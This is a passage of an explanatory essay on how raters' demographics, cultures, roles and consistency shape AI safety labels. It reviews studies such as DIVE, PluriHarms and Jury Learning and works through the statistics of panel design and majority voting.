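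Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive to harm against some of these groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate that harm. The wording of the task may also contribute. All raters judged toxicity *to the target group*, so outsiders were judging harm to others, while insiders were judging something close to harm to themselves. In DIVE, people gave higher scores when they judged for others. That tendency would make outsiders look harsher here, though it can't explain the result for Asians.

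Black raters were the harshest ethnic group in DIVE, yet in *ModelCitizens* they judged posts about Black people less harshly than outsiders did. The difference between the tasks helps explain this apparent conflict. DIVE's raters gave their own reactions to images on many subjects, most of which had nothing to do with Black people, while the raters in *ModelCitizens* judged how a statement would affect one named group. A developer who added Black raters to a panel to catch more anti-Black content, because they were strict in DIVE, might find that the panel flagged less of it.

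Showing a post alongside other comments reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders about content on Black and Asian people, but increased it for the other six groups. On average, the added comments led outsiders to miss more of the harm that insiders saw, although outsiders still judged more harshly overall. A language model wrote both the posts and the comments, so the pattern could differ in real conversations, where insiders can often tell whether the speaker belongs to their group.

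Suvarna and colleagues use "amplified harm" for cases where only outsiders see toxicity and "missed harm" for cases where only insiders do. Both terms imply that the insiders are right. That is reasonable when judging what hurts a group, because its members have better evidence, but less clearly so when deciding what a platform should allow, because outsiders also have a stake in that.

### Same order, different numbers

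One group can score more harshly than another without noticing anything the other misses. Suppose one group scores three images 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. The second group is harsher by one point, but both put the images in the same order. If the developer counts any score of 2 or more as unsafe, the first group flags one image and the second flags two. The gap would disappear if the developer subtracted each group's average from its scores before comparing them.

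This correction works only if the groups agree on the order. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* offers a way to check this, using two measures of how well a group's scores from 0 to 4 follow a reference that sorts images into safe and unsafe.

Monotonic precision area measures how well a group's scores track severity at each step of the scale from 0 to 4. For each score s, the researchers calculate P(unsafe | score = s), the share of images with that score that the reference marks as unsafe. If the scores track severity, this share rises with every step. The measure rewards rises and penalises falls.

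Weighted recall area is about broad distinctions. It adds up, over all scores s, the product

P(score < s | safe) × P(score = s | unsafe)

and so gives roughly the chance that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one.

A group can do well on the second measure and badly on the first. For example, the reference might mark as unsafe 10% of the images that a group scores 0, 40% of those at each score from 1 to 3, and 80% of those it scores 4. The group separates mild images from severe ones, but an image it scores 3 is no more likely to be marked unsafe than one it scores 1.

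When they applied the measures to DIVE, the researchers first compared each group's ratings with the verdicts of trained raters who followed written guidelines. Latinx and East Asian raters scored lowest on fine steps, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as everyone else. As East Asian raters' ratings rose from 1 to 3, the chance that the trained raters had called the image unsafe did not consistently rise. Both groups agreed with the guidelines about broad levels of severity but ordered the finer steps differently.

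When the researchers used the rest of the crowd as the reference, Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures. They therefore disagreed with other raters partly about which images were worse, even when only broad distinctions counted. Subtracting a fixed amount from Black raters' ratings to close DIVE's headline gap would not make them match White raters' ratings. Black raters did not stand out in this way when the reference was the trained raters' verdicts. The researchers suggest that this may be because the guidelines were written with harms to historically marginalised groups in mind.

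The new analysis found a similar pattern in 107,620 online comments that Kumar and colleagues collected in 2021. They had already reported that religious raters were more likely to give high toxicity scores. The new analysis adds that higher scores from people for whom religion is important matched the other raters' view of severity less closely than other people's higher scores did.

A low result on these measures means only that a group's ratings differ from the chosen reference, not that the group rates badly. The researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

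### Developers, crowdworkers and students

Raters' jobs and training can matter as much as their demographics. The experts in DICES were harsher than the crowd, but DIVE may show the reverse. Five "policy raters", trained in safety guidelines, had already judged each image in DIVE, and a majority of the five called the image unsafe in only 24% of cases. They also judged safe many of the images that the diverse raters considered biased and therefore harmful.

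Much of this follows from how Rastogi and colleagues chose the images. They gave priority to images that only one or two of the five policy raters had objected to, so a majority of policy raters had passed these. The published counts imply that a majority vote of policy raters labelled about 53% of the images in the source collection unsafe. The comparison also used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores, which makes the diverse raters look stricter. DIVE is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of rater disagree about particular images, but it gives little support to the claim that policy raters are milder in general.

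For a more direct comparison of roles we have to turn from safety to quality. Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared four groups of people who judged the same four chatbots:

- 46 students who judged conversations that they had just had themselves;
- eight students who read other people's conversations;
- 32 crowdworkers who read other people's conversations;
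- three chatbot developers who did the same.

The raters judged eight qualities, including grammar, relevance and whether the chatbot contradicted itself. For each quality, they gave scores from 1 to 5 (Likert ratings) and also picked the better of two conversations (pairwise choices).

The groups agreed poorly on single conversations, whichever method they used. Krippendorff's alpha between groups was rarely above 0.5 and often below 0.3. Finch and colleagues also tested whether the groups saw the same differences between chatbots, and the results depended on the method. For each pair of chatbots, they calculated an effect size, which measures how far apart a group placed the two, and compared it across groups. With Likert ratings, the effect sizes of students and crowdworkers rarely differed by more than 0.2, which is usually considered small. The groups differed more with pairwise choices.

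The developers placed the chatbots further apart than any other group did on 15 of the 16 combinations of quality and method. For grammar, their average effect size on Likert ratings was 1.10, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. People who build chatbots may notice faults that others overlook, but there were only three developers, so the difference could also be particular to those individuals.

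The finding about pairwise choices is surprising, because a harsh rater who marks every answer down by a point should still pick the same winner. One possible reason is that pairwise choices magnify small differences. If students rate two chatbots 3.1 and 3.0, and crowdworkers rate them 3.0 and 3.1, the two groups almost agree, but they might give opposite answers every time if they have to choose.

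The result could also be partly noise. Each group made fewer pairwise judgements than Likert ratings (200 against 400 among the students who chatted themselves, for example), so the groups' pairwise results would differ more by chance. Finch and colleagues also had to use different kinds of effect size for ratings and choices, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. I think the result is a reason to doubt that pairwise labels are unaffected by who makes them, but it doesn't prove that they are worse than ratings.

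For preference labels, differences in how harshly DIVE's raters score answers may matter less than differences in how they rank them. For the parent who wants to get into a teenager's phone, a strict panel might give the answer that explains a method a harm score of 3 and the refusal a 1, while a lenient panel gives them 1 and 0. Both panels label the refusal as less harmful, so a reward model learns the same preference from either label. The developer can't tell from the label that the strict panel found the first answer seriously harmful and the lenient panel found it barely harmful.

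If both answers are refusals, one curt and the other with a lecture about privacy, they are close in quality, and a small difference in what the panels value can reverse the label. Developers often compare answers this close, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Allowing ties, as the five-point preference scale described by Lambert does, removes some of the reversals that come from forcing raters to choose. If raters also scored each answer separately, their scores would show whether two panels with opposite labels hold opposite views or are both nearly indifferent.

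## How much disagreement does group membership explain?

Demographic groups explain only a small part of why raters disagree. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight safety datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* and found that raters' demographics accounted for about 5% of the differences between raters in overall harshness. That is enough to shift a large panel's average, but knowing a rater's group helps little in predicting how they will judge a particular answer.

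### Splitting a rating into parts

Saakyan and colleagues used a multilevel model, a statistical method that treats every rating as a sum:

rating = average + group effects + rater effect + item effect + residual

Suppose raters score images from 0 to 4, the average score is 1.0, and a woman gives a violent image a 2. The model might add 0.1 to the average because she is a woman, 0.3 because she is stricter than most women, and 1.2 because most people find the image worse than average. This gives a predicted score of 2.6, so the residual is −0.6. She may have had a particular reason to mind this image less, or she may have clicked carelessly. If she rates each image only once, the model can't separate these two explanations.

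The researchers first fitted the model without group effects to estimate the rater variance, which measures how much people differ in overall harshness. They then added each rater's demographics and fitted the model again. If members of a group tend to be strict or lenient together, the group effects account for some of the differences first attributed to individual raters, and the rater variance falls. The percentage fall is the share of rater variance that demographics explain. The researchers also tested whether adding demographics improved the model's fit by more than would be expected by chance.

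They did the same with cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The zones reflect how traditional or secular a country's values are, and how much its people emphasise survival or self-expression. They don't always follow geography. For example, the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

The researchers searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. Four contain ratings of AI outputs: DIVE, PRISM, the larger DICES collection (DICES-990) and CulturalFrames, which covers stereotypes in generated images. The other four (NLPositionality, D3, CREHate and Severity) contain ratings of hate speech, offensive posts and other harmful text.

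| Dataset | Fall in rater variance after adding demographics | Fall after adding cultural zones |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
| D3 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | 5.2% | 5.1% |

\* The improvement in fit was not statistically significant.

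The average for cultural zones depends heavily on CulturalFrames, and would be 3.2% without it. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so some of the apparent difference between cultures may come from the images. Adding demographics produced the largest fall in unexplained variance in NLPositionality, but that fall was not statistically significant. Adding even irrelevant predictors to a model tends to reduce unexplained variance a little, so the percentages need to be read alongside the significance tests.

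Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics cut the rater variance by a further 4.6% on average and improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. This suggests that culture explains some disagreement that age, gender and ethnicity do not. The evidence is weaker for CulturalFrames and D3 because they have no data on ethnicity, so the zones may reflect ethnic differences there. In DIVE, whose raters all lived in the UK or the US, cultural zones added nothing once the model included demographics.

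### Five per cent of what?

These percentages are shares of the variance between raters, which is only part of all disagreement. Suppose the total variance of a set of ratings is 1.0, with 0.30 between raters, 0.30 between images and 0.40 in the residual. Differences between images can't explain why two people disagree about the same image, so the relevant variance is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. Demographics that explain 5% of the variance between raters explain 0.015 of that 0.70, or about 2%.

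Such a small share matters more when the developer averages over more people. If there are two groups of equal size, a variance of 0.015 between them corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 points on the scale from 0 to 4, close to the gap between women and men in DIVE. If two panels of five people were drawn from the *same* group, differences in individual harshness alone would typically separate their averages by about 0.34 points, more than the gap between the groups. With 100 people on each panel, the typical difference falls to about 0.08 points, so the gap between the groups stands out clearly.

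Demographics can still matter to a developer with five raters per item. If different people rate each item, individual quirks largely cancel out across thousands of items. A workforce drawn mostly from one group shifts all those labels in the same direction, and collecting more labels from the same workforce doesn't correct the shift. Small shifts can also change verdicts on borderline items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, in most of the datasets they could check, about 10% of items would be called unsafe by only one cultural group.

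The 5% figure also misses some group differences, because the model estimates a single shift for each group across all items. If women rated sexual images more harshly than men did, and violent images more mildly by the same amount, their average shift would be zero and the difference would be counted in the residual. Detecting it requires comparing the groups item by item.

### The group association index

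Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a measure that does this. The group association index compares how well members of a group agree with each other and how well they agree with everyone else:

group association index = agreement inside the group / agreement with outsiders

An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, so group membership doesn't help predict who will agree with whom. An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the reverse, which can happen when a broad label covers people with quite different views.

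Suppose every rater flags 50 of 100 images as harmful. On average, two members of a group agree on 80 images, while a member and an outsider agree on 70. Two raters who each flagged half the images at random would agree on about 50, so the agreement beyond chance is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 within the group and (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 with outsiders. The index is the ratio of the two, 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The group has a distinctive view of which images are harmful, but its members flag as many as everyone else, so a model that measures only an average shift would miss the difference.

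To check whether an index could have arisen by chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculate the agreement. They keep each person's ratings together, which matters because a hundred ratings from one person are much weaker evidence about a group than one rating each from a hundred people.

In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues found values close to 1 for most broad groups:

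- women scored 1.04 and men 0.98;
- the three age groups ranged from 0.97 to 1.05;
- the five ethnic groups ranged from 0.98 for East Asian raters to 1.12 for Black raters.

Combining age and ethnicity revealed larger differences. The index was 1.39 for Black Gen Z raters (aged 18 to 27) and 1.30 for Black millennials (28 to 43), but only 1.06 for Black raters aged 44 and over. White Gen Z raters scored 1.19. The index for Gen Z as a whole was 1.04, so a developer who recruited by age alone would have little reason to expect these differences. Combining age and gender did not reveal comparable differences. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier study of chatbot safety ratings with a similar pattern, in which raters differed little by ethnicity or gender alone but did differ by the two combined.

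The index is the ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, so it can be high even when members agree little with each other, as long as they agree even less with outsiders. Black Gen Z raters had an index of 1.39, but agreement across the whole DIVE pool was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If Black Gen Z raters agreed with outsiders at that level, their agreement with each other would be about 0.33, which is still low. Replacing one Black Gen Z rater with another could therefore change many verdicts.

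### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average. Women in DIVE gave higher harm scores than men on average, but many women gave lower scores than many men.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing raters' demographic groups helps to predict their individual judgements. They started with models that learn to predict how each rater will label toxic content, and added components shared by everyone in the same group. The additions did not significantly improve the predictions.

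Orlikowski and other researchers returned to the question with large language models in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Training the models on raters' gender, age, race and education again did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings, while training on an individual's own past ratings helped by a relatively large margin. This shows that a person's earlier ratings contain much more information about their next one than those four demographic facts do, but groups could still differ in their average views.

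*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) allows a broader test because its raters also answered questions about their values, empathy and online experience. In the study, 100 people in the US each rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination.

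The contrast between 27.3% and 2.3% partly reflects the choice of prompts, which ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous. Almost everyone will rate a dangerous request above a harmless one. If all 150 prompts had been borderline, they would have differed less, and the raters' traits would probably have explained a larger share of the variation. Li and colleagues make the related point that traits can't explain much when most of the variation lies between prompts.

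People with more experience of online toxicity, or who used social media more often, tended to give higher harm ratings. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Unlike in DIVE, race and ethnicity did not predict ratings on their own. But these findings come from only 100 people. In an ordinary regression, ten irrelevant traits would by chance explain about a tenth of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. The researchers' trait model accounted for differences between prompts but had no separate term for each rater, so it treated one person's 150 ratings too much like ratings from 150 people. This makes the effects of traits look more certain than they are.

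Some researchers think moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do, and Saakyan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Davani and colleagues as evidence. PluriHarms supports this idea less than one might expect. Li and colleagues measured moral concerns and life-guiding values as well as demographics, but all the traits together explained little, and the strongest predictors concerned online experience. However, the researchers compressed 21 psychological measures into three rather vague dimensions, which may have hidden more specific effects.

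The best evidence that individuals differ in lasting ways comes from predicting their ratings. Li and colleagues gave ratings of 100 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict one person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points when the example ratings came from that person and 25.4 points when they were averages across all raters. If people departed from the average only by chance, their own ratings should not have helped. Some of the gain may come from simple habits, such as scoring everything high, so it does not prove that each person has a detailed and stable view of harm.

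### Why recruit by demographics at all?

Even if individual differences matter more, developers still have reasons, mainly practical ones, to recruit by age, gender or ethnicity. They know applicants' demographics, or can ask for them, before anyone has rated anything. Saakyan and colleagues accept that moral values and rating behaviour predict labels better, but argue that collecting this information is expensive and hard to scale. Rastogi and colleagues likewise treat demographics as a stand-in for lived experience.

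The reply is reasonable, because choosing a panel is a different problem from predicting one person's judgements. Recruiting both women and men makes a panel less likely to miss a view that is more common among women, even if the developer can't predict how any particular woman will rate an item. Group membership helps here even when it is a weak proxy for a person's views, provided that the groups differ on the kind of content being rated.

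Because group membership only weakly predicts how someone will rate, one person is a poor representative of their group. If demographics explain 5% of the variance between raters, the other 95% is between people in the same group. A panel with one Black woman, one White man and so on would mostly record those individuals' own views, and it would need several people from each group to distinguish the group's view from one member's.

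Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest ranking demographic characteristics by the highest index among their groups. In DIVE, the highest index is 1.12 for ethnicity, 1.05 for age and 1.04 for gender, so a developer who can vary only one characteristic should choose ethnicity. The ranking could differ for another task.

A developer could also select directly for differences in judgement. OpenAI's hiring test for InstructGPT favoured applicants whose judgements matched the researchers'. A developer could use the same kind of test to find careful applicants who disagree with each other, and hire people from each side of the disagreement. This would take more work than asking for someone's age, but much less than a long questionnaire about values.

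### Are inconsistent raters the problem?

Recruiting raters who are likely to disagree only makes sense if their disagreement reflects real views. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of it may not. Their most striking result is that 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped when they dropped inconsistent raters, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because of how they measured inconsistency.

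Since nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, the researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in random sets of the same rater's scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the same size

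A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm and five about company finances, and both give every finance prompt a 10. The first thinks any question about self-harm is dangerous and gives all five a 90, so the variance within the theme is zero and the ratio is 0. The second judges each question by how much dangerous detail it asks for and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. This rater's ratio is about 1.1, which looks worse than random. Yet each might give exactly the same scores again next week. The first rater does better on this measure because they make fewer distinctions, and they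 are also harsher, with an average score of 50 against the second rater's 30.

Some of the researchers' own results fit this explanation. In their model of the inconsistency ratio, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation not explained by traits, while differences between raters accounted for about 11%. The ratio therefore depends more on the theme than on the rater, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

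The filter also removed half the panel, because the researchers split the raters at the median and kept only the more consistent half. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so some of those removed had scored more consistently than chance.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority vote on each of 150 prompts. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to add the effects of two opposite filters. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped only 11.3% of verdicts.

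Even that may overstate the filter's effect. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, on which any two panels of five can easily disagree. The paper does not report how often dropping a random half of the raters would flip verdicts, which is the comparison needed to distinguish the filter's effect from chance.

The filter makes the panel stricter without changing its demographics, so a developer who checked only age, gender and ethnicity would not notice the change. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, so removing the most inconsistent people mostly removes lenient ones. The consistent half's average rating is 13 points above the other half's, and between 6 and 7 points above the full panel's.

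Many of the lenient raters may really have been careless, since someone who answers without reading may well give middling scores to prompts that deserve high ones. Comparing each rater's scores for equivalent prompts gives better evidence of instability than the inconsistency ratio. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases. They differed by more than 30 points for 5.0% of raters on a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives, and for 24.2% on a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Some of the disagreement on serious content is therefore probably noise, but these figures come from only three pairs of prompts.

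A fairer filter would test whether raters judge the same item the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items again, preferably in a later session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. In the self-harm example, both raters would pass, and the panel's labels would still show the disagreement about how dangerous those questions are.

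## What happens to the final label when independent votes come from a uniform or a mixed panel?

When panel members vote independently, a majority vote can turn a moderate difference between two groups into nearly opposite labels. A uniform panel can also look more consistent than a mixed one simply because nobody on it holds the other group's view. Both effects follow from arithmetic alone, but how often they change real safety labels is less certain.

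### Five votes on one answer

Take the answer that explains how to get into a teenager's locked phone. Suppose that members of group X, who care a lot about teenagers' privacy, each flag it with probability 0.7, and members of group Y with probability 0.3. Five raters vote without discussing it, and the majority decides. A panel of five Xs flags the answer if three, four or five of them do:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

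The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three raters flag it, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four do. The same method gives the other probabilities in the table, which also covers the rule "unsafe if anyone objects".

| Panel | Flags by majority vote | Flags if anyone objects |
|---|---|---|
| Five X | 0.837 | 0.998 |
| Three X, two Y | 0.585 | 0.987 |
| Two X, three Y | 0.415 | 0.969 |
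| Five Y | 0.163 | 0.832 |

Individual members of X and Y differ by 40 percentage points, but panels of five that decide by majority differ by 67. A majority vote moves any probability above one half towards 1 and any probability below one half towards 0, so the gap widens here because the two groups are on opposite sides of one half. If members of X flagged an answer with probability 0.2 and members of Y with probability 0.1, the panels would flag it with probabilities of about 0.06 and 0.01, narrowing the gap from 10 points to 5. Majority voting therefore exaggerates group differences on divisive items and reduces them on items that few people in either group would flag.

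Two all-X panels reach the same verdict 73% of the time (0.837² + 0.163²). Two panels that each have three Xs and two Ys do so only 51% of the time. A developer who judged panels by repeatability would choose the all-X panel, but it is more repeatable because it leaves out Y. An all-X and an all-Y panel agree only 27% of the time. If the developer picked one of the two groups at random for each new panel, two panels would agree 50% of the time on average.

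Agreement within the panel gives the same misleading impression. Two members of X give the same vote 58% of the time, while two randomly chosen members of the three-to-two panel do so 48% of the time. The mixed panel agrees less often because it contains two groups that see the answer differently, not because its members are more careless.

A probability of 0.7 could mean that 70% of X would always flag the answer, or that each member would flag it 70% of the time. The figures for newly recruited panels are the same either way. But if people's views are fixed, asking the same five raters again will always produce the same verdict, so getting the same verdict twice doesn't show that five other people would agree with them.

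### When one objection is enough

The rule "unsafe if anyone objects" shrinks the gap between the all-X and all-Y panels from 67 points to 17 by making every panel much harsher. Under this rule, the two panels agree 83% of the time, mostly because both flag nearly everything.

The rule does protect minorities, since two Ys can't outvote an objecting X, but it also makes panels more likely to flag harmless answers. If each rater has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless recipe, by mistake or for some unusual reason, a majority of five flags it about 0.1% of the time. If one objection is enough, five raters flag it 23% of the time and 20 raters 64%. Under this rule, a developer who adds raters to improve coverage also makes the panel stricter, even if the new raters are just like the old ones.

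### What a quota steadies

A quota fixes how many panel members come from each group. Its effect is easiest to see in the average of four votes, where 1 means "unsafe" and 0 means "safe". If half of the available raters are Xs and half are Ys, the average vote across the whole pool is 0.5.

With two raters from each group, the variance of the panel's average, which measures how much it would change from one panel to the next, is

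(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7) / 4² = 0.0525

With four raters drawn at random from the pool, it is

(0.5 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.0625

The random panel varies more because it sometimes contains three or four members of the same group. The quota removes that source of variation. A random panel would need about 4.8 raters to get the variance down to 0.0525, so the quota reduces variance by nearly as much as adding one rater would.

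The average from an all-X panel of four has the same variance as the quota panel's, 0.0525, but it centers on 0.7 instead of 0.5. Measuring only the variance would therefore not distinguish the two designs.

A quota steadies the label more when the groups' flagging rates are further apart. If X flagged the answer with probability 0.55 and Y with 0.45, a quota would cut the variance by only 1%. Demographic gaps in safety ratings are often closer to this size, so the better reason for a quota is usually that it guarantees the panel includes votes from each group.

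### Which images change sides in DIVE?

Rastogi and colleagues tested how the choice of rater pool changes the safety label for the 1,000 images in DIVE. They put one group, such as South Asian raters, in one pool and everyone else in another. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from each pool and averaged each pool's ratings separately. They counted an image as unsafe for a pool if that pool's average exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that were unsafe for one pool but not the other in at least half of the repetitions.

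Averaging scores gives more weight to strong feelings than a majority vote does. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4 average 1.6, so with a threshold of 1.5 the image would be labelled unsafe, though three of the five raters saw no harm in it.

The ethnic pools differed most clearly on bias. The South Asian, Latinx and Black pools each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images (about 5–6%) that the other raters passed. The White pool passed 17 bias images that non-White raters flagged. The South Asian and Black pools also flagged several violent images that everyone else passed, and the South Asian pool did the same for sexually explicit images.

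Women flagged between 9 and 14 more images of each type than men did, and most of the images that men flagged were also flagged by women. So an all-male panel would miss some images that women object to, while an all-female panel would miss few that men object to. Age made little difference for violent and explicit images, but Gen Z raters caught more bias than older raters did. Average harm scores hardly differed by age, so this difference isn't visible in them.

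These counts leave out many images on which the pool matters less. Under a majority vote, the answer about the teenager's phone would be counted, because 70% of the time an all-X panel would flag it and an all-Y panel would pass it. If the groups' probabilities of flagging it were 0.6 and 0.4, this would happen only 47% of the time, and the answer would not be counted.

The main weakness of the ethnic comparisons is that few people from each group rated each image. Each image got about 32 ratings, or roughly six from each of the five ethnic groups. Repeatedly drawing five ratings from the same six doesn't show how another six Black raters would have rated the image, and two or three unusually strict people could be enough to make an image qualify. The comparison between women and men is more reliable because each group supplied about 16 ratings per image. It would help to know how many images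 qualify when raters are assigned to pools at random.

### Items that only one culture calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues estimated how many items a panel would wrongly pass as safe if it left out people with certain cultural values. They sorted countries into four quadrants by the same two contrasts used for the cultural zones, traditional or secular values and survival or self-expression. They count an item as "culturally sensitive" if it would be judged unsafe in exactly one quadrant.

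A simple vote in each quadrant would be unreliable, because some quadrants have only a few raters for an item. The researchers required at least three, and also tried to exclude quadrants whose raters all shared a gender, age group or ethnicity. They then calculated, for each quadrant, the probability H that more than half of its people would call the item unsafe. They started by treating every possible share as equally likely, and updated this with the ratings. The score for a quadrant is

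S = H for this quadrant × (1 − H) for each of the others

An item is culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant. For example, one post attacked the Roman Catholic Church for being slow to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did. H is about 0.98 for the traditional quadrant and 0.002 for the secular one, so S is about 0.98.

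The share of culturally sensitive items was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate, 10.9% in D3 and only 3.0% (two of 66 items) in Severity. These are shares of all testable items, although the paper also calls the result a false negative rate, which would normally mean a share of the unsafe items. Except in Severity, the researchers counted any score above "completely safe" on scales with several steps as unsafe, so people may have found some of the items only slightly harmful.

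Chance could produce a good part of the 10%. With eight raters in each of two quadrants, an item qualifies if at least five raters in one quadrant flag it and at most three in the other do. If every rater in both quadrants had the same 30% chance of flagging the item, it would still qualify 9% of the time. At 50% it would qualify 26% of the time, and at 10% almost never. When Saakyan and colleagues required S above 0.7, the overall share fell to about 3%.

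The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real cultural difference. In DICES-990, the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant alone flagged 107 items, and the secular, self-expressive quadrant alone flagged 23. If the two quadrants have similar numbers of raters, chance should produce similar counts in both directions. A panel without the first quadrant would therefore probably flag fewer items, though the exact share it would miss is uncertain. Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate.

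Adding the missing quadrant to the panel may not change the label. Suppose five raters from each of the four quadrants judge an item, and those from the added quadrant each flag it with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. On average, seven of the 20 raters flag it, so a majority vote usually passes it, as it would have without the added quadrant.

Alternatively, the panel could take a majority vote within each quadrant and call the item unsafe if the majority in any quadrant does. The quadrant that objects then flags the item 94% of the time. If every rater had a 10% chance of flagging a harmless item, this rule would flag it about 3% of the time, compared with 88% if one objection from any of the 20 raters were enough. But someone has to decide which groups get this veto, and each new group adds some false alarms.

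### Choosing the jury after collecting the votes

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed letting developers decide, after the ratings are collected, whose votes count. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge an unrated comment. The developer decides how many jury seats go to, say, women or Black raters. The system then repeatedly fills those seats with matching raters, predicts their votes and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

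In the study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share in the juries implied by the original dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. With these juries, the algorithm's verdict changed on 14% of comments.

The 14% figure shows that the choice of whose labels to follow can affect a substantial minority of decisions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of demographics. Gordon and colleagues attribute the change partly to their system's better predictions of individual jurors' ratings. Its average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that gives one answer for everyone. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because of the new prediction method. We also can't tell from the figure whether the new juries were harsher.

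The system predicts these votes, and with an error of 0.62, many of them could be wrong. The predictions may be least accurate for the people the moderators most wanted to add, because the system has few examples to learn from when a group makes up a tiny part of the dataset. But the system predicts each person's vote separately, so it doesn't treat a group as if it had one opinion.

### More items or more raters?

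A developer with money for 1,000 ratings could get one rating for each of 1,000 answers, or 20 for each of 50. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked which design would more reliably show that one model is better than another.

The study used a simulator, so the researchers knew in advance which of two models, A or B, matched people better. For each item, the simulator draws a set of probabilities for the possible labels, such as 60% "safe" and 40% "unsafe", from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. The simulated people and model A both draw their labels using these probabilities. Model B uses a version with added noise, so it matches people less well. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and tested whether each design could distinguish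 model A's real advantage from chance.

The best design depended on the metric used to score the models. Suppose that 60% of people call an answer safe and 40% call it unsafe, while a model's simulated responses are 90% safe and 10% unsafe. *Accuracy* measures only whether the most common label matches, so the model gets a perfect score. *Total variation* adds up the absolute differences in each label's share, which gives |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. A perfect match would score 0.

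When measuring accuracy, each item counts only as a match or a mismatch. Extra raters help settle which label is more common, but spending the same money on new items often gives more information. Measuring total variation requires an estimate of the 60% share, and one rater's vote can only give an estimate of 0% or 100%. With 80 raters, the estimate will typically be within about five or six percentage points of the truth.

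Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, list the smallest budgets that worked when the noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities:

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (online comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

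A single rater per item is not always best for accuracy. For job-related tweets with 12 possible labels, the best design had 100 raters per item, perhaps because it takes more people to find the most common of 12 labels.

Copying the designs for total variation directly would be unwise. A budget of 500 ratings, with 80 per conversation, covers only about six conversations. Six are enough in the simulator because model B is worse in the same general way in every conversation. A real model may be fine on recipes and violence but bad on self-harm, and a test with six conversations could easily miss that.

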